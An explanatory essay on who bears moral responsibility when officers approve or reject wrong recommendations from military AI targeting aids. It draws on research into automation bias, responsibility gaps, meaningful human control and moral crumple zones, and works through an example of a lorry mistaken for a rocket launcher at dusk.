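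An article for the Australian Army Research Centre describes some military ethicists' fear that a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for being blamed, would weaken soldiers' moral self-restraint. The Belgian results don't support that fear, since Salatino and colleagues report that the AI didn't affect how often participants attacked. But nobody died in the simulation, and an effect on restraint might take months to develop.

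Research on orders suggests that when one person feels less responsible, another doesn't necessarily feel more responsible. *Only giving orders?* measured people's sense of agency, or the feeling of having caused something, partly by asking how much time passed between an action and its effect. The time tends to seem shorter to people who feel that they caused the effect. Receiving orders weakened the sense of agency, and the people who gave the orders didn't feel enough agency to make up for it. A captain and her commander might therefore both feel that a strike was somebody else's doing.

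Refusing an order may not restore the sense of agency either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. Both studies concern orders from people, so they are only analogies for software recommendations. The analogy is closest when a commander has made clear that he expects officers to approve them.

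### Whom other people blame

Surveys suggest that the public can shift some of the blame from people to machines. In *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the people who worked with it.

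The case comes from a philosophical thought experiment in which the weapon deliberately kills enemy soldiers who have surrendered. A decision-support system that mistakes a lorry for a launcher hasn't chosen to do wrong. The public might also excuse the captain less than the people involved with an autonomous weapon, because she made the final decision.

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a dilemma closer to one a commander might face. In three surveys, a human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone could strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Participants expected the same decision from machines and people, but their blame depended on both who decided and what the decision was. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) attributes such differences to people accepting justifications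 for a human's decision because they can imagine how the human sees the situation.

This may help a captain who has to explain herself, because people can picture her having only a blurred image and a minute to decide. But the dilemma doesn't involve a false positive, since the compound is a real target and the child is a bystander. The agents also decided alone, with no advice to follow or reject.

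Research on self-driving cars suggests that the effort an operator makes to prevent an error would affect how much people blame her. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,647 participants. Given no details of an accident, people blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers. Their judgements also depended heavily on intention and on how much effort the driver or vehicle had made to prevent the accident. If people judge military operators the same way, an officer who spent ten minutes checking a wrong recommendation would get less blame than one who spent 20 seconds, even if the strike and the deaths were identical.

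### Following wrong advice or rejecting right advice

An operator can make either error by following the aid or by rejecting it.

| | She attacks a lorry (false positive) | She spares a launcher (false negative) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows wrong advice | The aid said "attack" | The aid said "hold" |
| She rejects right advice | The aid said "hold" | The aid said "attack" |

The bottom left case looks the worst for the operator, because she killed someone and a record shows that the aid advised against it. She has two excuses in the top right case, because she did what the aid recommended and the enemy did the killing.

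The other two cases are harder to compare. If she follows a wrong recommendation to attack, she can blame the aid, but her action killed the lorry driver. If she rejects a correct one, she can't blame the aid, but she only failed to prevent the deaths of her own side's soldiers. The research on harmful inaction that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people would blame her less in the second case, but it doesn't show how much ignoring a recommendation would add to the blame.

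People in charge can lose their jobs after a warning is ignored. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. Douer and Meyer recount that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and that its chief executive and the two heads of its equities business resigned. Fraud-detection systems produce many false alarms, so ignoring one warning may be reasonable at the time, but after a disaster people focus on the correct warning and overlook the hundreds of false ones.

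The US Navy forced out officers for failing to act on the Stark but disciplined nobody for the Vincennes's mistaken shootdown of an airliner, which doesn't fit the idea that people blame inaction less than action. But the two cases differ in other ways, and an armed force may care more about its own sailors than survey respondents would.

An armed force's records could matter as much as people's opinions. If its software logs every rejected recommendation and asks the officer for a reason, but lets her approve a strike with one click, rejecting carries more personal risk than approving. An officer who mainly wants to avoid blame would then approve doubtful strikes more often. Asking for a reason in both cases would reduce that pressure, but each approval would take a little longer.

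## Is the person who approves a recommendation morally responsible for its errors?

A captain who approves a strike on a lorry may get most of the blame without deserving it. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she had control over what she did and either knew the relevant facts or could have found them out. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives a strict version of these conditions, in which a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can choose freely from a suitable set of alternatives.

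### What can an operator control and know?

An operator who has 20 seconds to approve or reject a name on a list has complete control over whether the force attacks. But she has no way to find out whether the man named is a militant, so her choice can't depend on it, and she has little control over whether the force attacks the right person.

The captain doesn't know that the system is wrong, either. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), meaningful control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits the context. This is more useful than requiring them to understand how the system reached its answer. Doctors can reasonably rely on a blood test whose chemistry they couldn't explain if it has a good record with similar patients. A captain can likewise rely on a system she can't inspect if she knows it has a good record with similar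 vehicles in similar conditions.

An operator who lacks this knowledge usually knows that she lacks it. She may not know that the vehicle is a lorry, but she knows that she hasn't watched the video. In a planned strike she could refuse to approve anything she hasn't checked, usually at little risk to anyone, so her ignorance is a poor excuse. But an air-defence crew may die if it refuses, so it has to act on whatever it knows.

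### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias argues that someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, because he knows what a candle normally does and so has control over it. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker can't predict its behaviour and its user often can't supervise it. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

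Having a person check the output may not close the responsibility gap. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He points out that if an expert could verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. An armed force that buys software because it has more footage than its staff can watch is in much the same position.

Matthias is too quick to conclude that nobody controls a system's errors because nobody can predict them individually. An engineer who can't say which lorry the system will mislabel can still measure how many it mislabels. Matthias argues that such statistics don't help assign responsibility because they don't guarantee against errors. But a commander who has seen the error rate and still orders attacks on every labelled vehicle has knowingly accepted some wrongful deaths. A responsibility gap is more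 plausible if the system keeps learning in the field, since last month's error rate may no longer hold.

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that an army can fight justly only if somebody can answer for the people it kills. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who decided to kill them or why. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He concludes that nobody can be blamed, because the designers built it to make choices they couldn't predict, the commander didn't order the killing, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

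Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but he expects armed forces to drop approval eventually because it slows them down. The reports about Lavender suggest that they can instead keep it and reduce it to 20 seconds. A dead man's relatives could then learn the name of the officer who approved the strike, but the only reason she could give them is that the system had recommended it, so Sparrow's requirement would be met in form only.

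### The people who put the system to use

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that nearly autonomous weapons create the responsibility gap Sparrow describes. They compare these weapons to learner drivers. Someone who gives a learner the car keys without accompanying or guiding him is negligent, even if the learner can almost drive. Warlords who arm children are likewise responsible for the killings that follow. The argument should apply even more easily to software that only recommends attacks, since such software is much less like a person than a child is.

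The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reached a similar conclusion in 2019. He argued that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. With decision support, a commander controls whether the system is used, on which targets, and how long his officers have to check its recommendations.

This answers the question about control better than the one about knowledge. If a soldier with a spotless record murders a prisoner, his commander could have prevented it by leaving him in barracks, but nobody thinks the commander is to blame. The soldier can take the blame and software can't, as Himmelreich's supporters might reply, but the lack of anyone else to blame doesn't make the commander guilty. So a small gap in responsibility can remain when a carefully tested system fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.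 The strike on the school in Minab is not such a case if commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence.

Someone may be responsible for an error even if an investigator can't identify them, so a failure to identify anyone doesn't necessarily show a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that more complex systems make it harder to identify who was responsible when something goes wrong. If three people each changed a setting and nobody kept a log, one of them may still be to blame for the error, and somebody may be to blame for the missing log.

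In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A general who accepted it would have good reason to ask about error rates. But accepting it can't make him blameworthy for an error he couldn't have prevented, just as volunteering for prison doesn't make an innocent man deserve it. The general would really be promising to explain what happened and make amends.

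### Does a tolerable failure rate remove the blame?

Simpson and Müller accept one kind of responsibility gap, which they illustrate with a bridge. Engineers don't build bridges to survive everything, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Instead, somebody sets how reliable a bridge must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, at least one of the user, the engineer and the regulator is responsible. The engineer may have put too much sand in the concrete, or a driver may have taken a 7-ton lorry over a bridge marked for 5 tons. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps away a properly built bridge, possibly nobody is responsible.

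Their other example, an anti-malarial drug, is closer to targeting software, because one bad result doesn't show whether either one meets its standard. Suppose the standard allows one patient in 1,000 to hallucinate. Whether a particular man's hallucinations fall within that allowance depends on how many other patients had them. If the drug meets the standard, nobody is blameworthy for his hallucinations, but the company that sells it is still responsible for them because it knew the drug could cause them.

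The argument might apply to decision support as follows. Suppose a government allows one wrong recommendation in 20. If tests find 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, the system meets the standard, and a lorry driver's death from a wrong recommendation doesn't by itself show that anyone did wrong. The government and the armed force are still responsible for the death and ought to explain it to his family. If the tests find 200 errors, somebody is to blame, possibly the developer who missed the standard, the official who approved the system anyway, or a commander who used it in conditions it wasn't built for.

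The lorry driver could object that he was never consulted. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can vote for stricter inspections, but he gets nothing from his enemy's targeting software and has no say in its error rate. Simpson and Müller make the fair distribution of risk their central question and argue that some autonomous weapons would distribute it fairly. But bridges are inspected and held to a public standard, while armed forces publish almost nothing about their systems' errors. A secret error rate set by the attackers may help excuse a captain who trusted it in good faith, but it doesn't show that the people who set it treated the driver fairly.

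### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. They say a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons in a situation, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. Tracing means its behaviour can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

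Having a person press the button doesn't by itself ensure that a strike responds to the relevant reasons, or that its errors can be traced to someone who understood the system. If a lorry is full of timber and the procedure gives nobody time to notice, the strike doesn't respond to the reason that matters most. If neither the captain nor her commander knows that the software fails at dusk, the error can't be traced to anyone who understood the system.

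Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Ethics and Information Technology, 2026) argues that the tracking condition demands too much. A thermostat is under its owner's control although it has no information about his reasons. If he forgets that a sick colleague is coming and leaves the room too cold, the fault is his. Wood also argues that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his weapon but uses it with gross negligence. These are fair points about single devices, but tracking seems a more reasonable demand on the whole arrangement of software, staff and procedures, because the people in it can respond to reasons even if the software can't.

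Wood's main claim is that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody approves its attacks or can call it back. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out only at night when farmers are at home. If it still destroys a bulldozer, the commander controlled the weapon and took a risk he understood. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what the commander has decided.

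By contrast, he considers decision-support systems the archetype of "will-offloading". The officer sees the recommendation before she has formed a view, and it frames everything she thinks afterwards. If she simply defers to it, she still formally makes every decision but is no longer making a moral choice. He adds that design and training can prevent this.

Wood is right that approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. But he compares a careful commander with a careless officer. A commander could also let software pick the place and hour for an autonomous weapon and launch it without thinking, while an officer could treat a recommendation as a lead and investigate it for an hour. Wood replies that someone who launches such a weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, because she can't change anything later. This is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't ensure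 that she is, and Wood assumes throughout that people act in good faith. The officer can also notice a school bus that arrived a minute ago. (Wood says his argument isn't necessarily a case in favour of weapons without oversight.)

Other writers prefer to speak of human command rather than human control. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deploying an autonomous system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a different work, argues that demands for control defeat the purpose of autonomy if they limit what the system can do, and that command could ease this tension. For decision support, a directive could state what an officer must see before she approves a strike and how many recommendations she may handle in an hour. An investigator could then check whether the directive was reasonable and who, if anyone, broke it. The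 directive would help less in situations its drafters hadn't foreseen.

### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

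A captain who approves recommendations is easy to blame for their errors because her name is on the approval, while the people who chose the training data and the cut-off score may have moved to other jobs. The Blog of the APA's *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022) points out that young adults already bear much of the moral burden of their country's wars, and that being culpable is bad for a person. It considers reducing this burden an advantage of autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems may instead leave the burden with a young officer while moving much of the control to other people.

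Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone shows how people misdirect blame, but being close to a failure doesn't make an operator innocent. The officer in the Stark's combat information centre was close to the failure, and he had enough warning to act. We have to know what an operator could have done before we can tell whether she is in a moral crumple zone.

### When does automation bias excuse?

Automation bias, like tiredness, tends to lead people into error, but neither is automatically an excuse. The operator's blame depends on whether she could reasonably have resisted it. If nine out of ten other competent and conscientious officers in her position would have noticed the timber, she is probably to blame for missing it, but if nine would have approved the strike as she did, the main fault lies with whoever designed the job.

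A captain can't blame automation bias if she has ten minutes, a clear picture and three recommendations to review, but reads her messages instead of watching the video. Another captain has 200 recommendations to clear before midnight, with the approval button on the first screen and the video three menus down. She could in theory have opened the video that mattered, but she couldn't have opened all of them, and she had no indication of which one it was.

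Suppose officers catch eight of ten wrong labels if they have five minutes for each recommendation, but only two if they have 30 seconds. The faster pace then accounts for six of the eight errors they miss. If one of those eight errors kills a driver, investigators can conclude only that the pace was probably the reason the officer missed it. They can be much more confident about the commander who ordered the pace, because over a whole campaign his order lets through six extra errors for every ten wrong labels. The case against the commander is therefore stronger than the excuse for any particular officer.

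The commander can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the errors. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper for the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that researchers had identified automation bias, opacity and poor incentives for accountability years before the systems used in Gaza and Iran went into service. They say that the United States and Israel formally let a person veto each recommendation, but organise oversight in a way that makes real control unlikely. If so, an officer who quickly approves a wrong recommendation is behaving as the research predicted, and responsibility lies largely with those who set the pace and designed the interface.

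Commanders could plead necessity. A commander under rocket fire may have to accept hurried decisions, and he deserves little blame for errors that would have occurred at any workable pace. Necessity doesn't excuse someone who hurries through a list of buildings to reach a daily total.

An operator can also be to blame for an error because of something she did or failed to do earlier. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel can't control the car at that moment, but she could have chosen not to set off exhausted. Similarly, a captain who has known for weeks that nobody can check recommendations at the required pace, and who never reports it, shares the blame for the errors that result. Her share is small if she had good reason to think that reporting the problem would change nothing and end her career.

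### Who is responsible for a missed threat?

If the captain rejects a correct recommendation, she fails to stop an enemy crew from killing, but she doesn't kill anyone herself. Many people think this is less bad than killing, but it matters that protecting others is her job. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is much more blameworthy than a passer-by who can't swim, although neither of them pushed anyone into the water. An operator who is assigned to protect a city but neglects her screen is blameworthy for the same reason as the lifeguard.

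The enemy's guilt doesn't reduce the operator's, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. An enemy crew that fires at a city's residents can be fully to blame for their deaths while the operator is also to blame for her neglect. If the crew fires lawfully at soldiers, it may have done nothing wrong in the conduct of the war, but the operator can still have failed the soldiers she was protecting.

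How much blame an operator deserves for overriding a correct alert depends on what the alert called for. Suppose that one alert in 50 is right. If it calls for a ten-second look at another display, ignoring it is negligent, even though doing so would be harmless 49 times out of 50. If it calls for a missile launch at an object that could be an airliner, and there is no time to look again, refusing is right unless a missed attack would be at least 49 times as bad as a mistaken launch. That decision is still right when the threat turns out to be real. The operator's motive matters too. Rejecting a recommendation because the vehicle looks like a timber lorry is different from rejecting it to avoid the inquiry that would follow a mistaken strike but not a missed launcher.

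Sometimes the system never shows the operator the threat. On the invented curves for launchers and lorries, raising the cut-off from 53 to 60 leaves 17 more of every 100 launchers unmarked. Suppose that, after this change, a launcher scores 56, nobody sees an alert, and its rockets kill four soldiers. The operator didn't know about the launcher and had no control over what happened, unless her orders were to search unmarked vehicles as well. Whoever raised the cut-off hid that launcher from her. A launcher that scored 45 would have gone unmarked at either setting, so its escape reflects the quality of the system more than the choice of cut-off.

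A commander who raises the cut-off for recommending a vehicle, and so leaves a launcher off the list, isn't necessarily to blame. Matthias mentions a lung-cancer program whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which are less dangerous. He thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for those false alarms if everyone clearly knew the program's limits beforehand. A commander who openly accepts more missed launchers to protect lorry drivers has the same defence. He would lose it if he raised the cut-off only to make the list look more accurate, or if he didn't warn his units that an unmarked vehicle was now more likely to be a launcher.

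### One vehicle, two endings

A system labels a vehicle parked beside a farm as a launcher and shows a probability of 0.95. That figure comes from the developer's tests in daylight, but it is now dusk. In dusk tests, only 60 of 100 such labels were right. The developer reported this in an appendix that the colonel in charge never read. He has ordered the captain to decide on one recommendation a minute, although the operation is planned and nothing requires such haste. The force's rule is to attack only when the probability is above 0.9. Two more minutes of video would show what the vehicle is carrying.

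In one ending, the captain approves the strike, and it kills the driver of a lorry full of timber. In the other, she refuses because she thinks the blurred shape might be timber, but the vehicle is a launcher, and its rockets kill four soldiers that evening.

Holding fire was the right decision in both endings because the real reliability was 0.6, and the vehicle's identity was a matter of luck. But the captain saw a reliability of 0.95, and the force's rule allowed her to attack at that level. She therefore has a fair excuse for approving, although she could have questioned the pace, and she needs none for refusing.

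The best option was to keep watching, which would have prevented both the driver's death and the soldiers' deaths. The colonel's order removed that option for no good reason, so he is to blame in both endings. The developer's appendix matters mainly in the case of the lorry. If the screen had shown 0.6, the captain wouldn't have approved the strike on the lorry. She would still have refused to attack the launcher, unless the lower figure had prompted her to ask for more time.

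Most of the positions above concern machines that act alone, so the tables extend them to this case.

**She approves, and the vehicle is a lorry**

| Position | Developer | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Not responsible for an unpredictable error, but perhaps for obscuring a known limit | Not responsible for an error he couldn't predict | Not responsible if she couldn't check (Matthias); responsible because she approved (Sparrow) |
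| Responsibility of those who deploy | Shares it if negligent | Mainly responsible | Shares it if careless |
| Moral crumple zone | Tends to escape blame | Tends to escape blame | Gets more blame than her control warrants |
| Tracking and tracing | Responsible for hiding what users needed to know | Responsible for not understanding the system he used | Less responsible, because nobody told her about dusk |
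| Tolerable failure rate | Blameworthy if the standard covered dusk | Blameworthy if the standard covered only daylight | Not blameworthy if she kept to the rules |
| Extending or offloading the will | Responsible for an interface that encouraged deference | Responsible for setting no limits, such as daylight only | Responsible for deferring, less so because of the pace |

**She refuses, and the vehicle is a launcher**

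| Position | Developer | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Not responsible, since the label was right | Responsible for the pace | Responsible, since she made the choice herself |
| Responsibility of those who deploy | Not responsible | Responsible for the pace | Responsible for a reasonable refusal |
| Moral crumple zone | Looks vindicated | Tends to escape blame | Gets blamed for overruling a correct machine |
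| Tracking and tracing | Not responsible, since the label tracked the facts | Responsible for leaving no time to look again | Not blameworthy, since she acted on a good reason |
| Tolerable failure rate | Not blameworthy | Blameworthy if the pace caused more missed threats than the standard allowed | Not blameworthy |
| Extending or offloading the will | Not responsible | Responsible for the pace | Responsible, because she used her own judgement, but not blameworthy |

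The positions differ more on the lorry case than on the launcher case, because the captain's refusal is clearly her own decision. A responsibility gap is hard to accept even in the lorry case, since the colonel could have read the appendix and allowed three minutes.

A responsibility gap is more plausible if everyone had acted better. Suppose the developer had tested the system thoroughly at dusk and found 95 of 100 labels correct, the colonel had allowed the captain as much time as she wanted, and she had watched the video for ten minutes. Suppose also that the timber lay under a tarpaulin and looked exactly like launch tubes, so she approved the strike. Matthias could say that nobody was responsible for the driver's death. Simpson and Müller could say that the force was responsible but nobody was blameworthy, provided it had imposed the risk fairly. Their answer seems better because it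 gives the driver's family someone to ask for an explanation and compensation, without wrongly blaming the captain.
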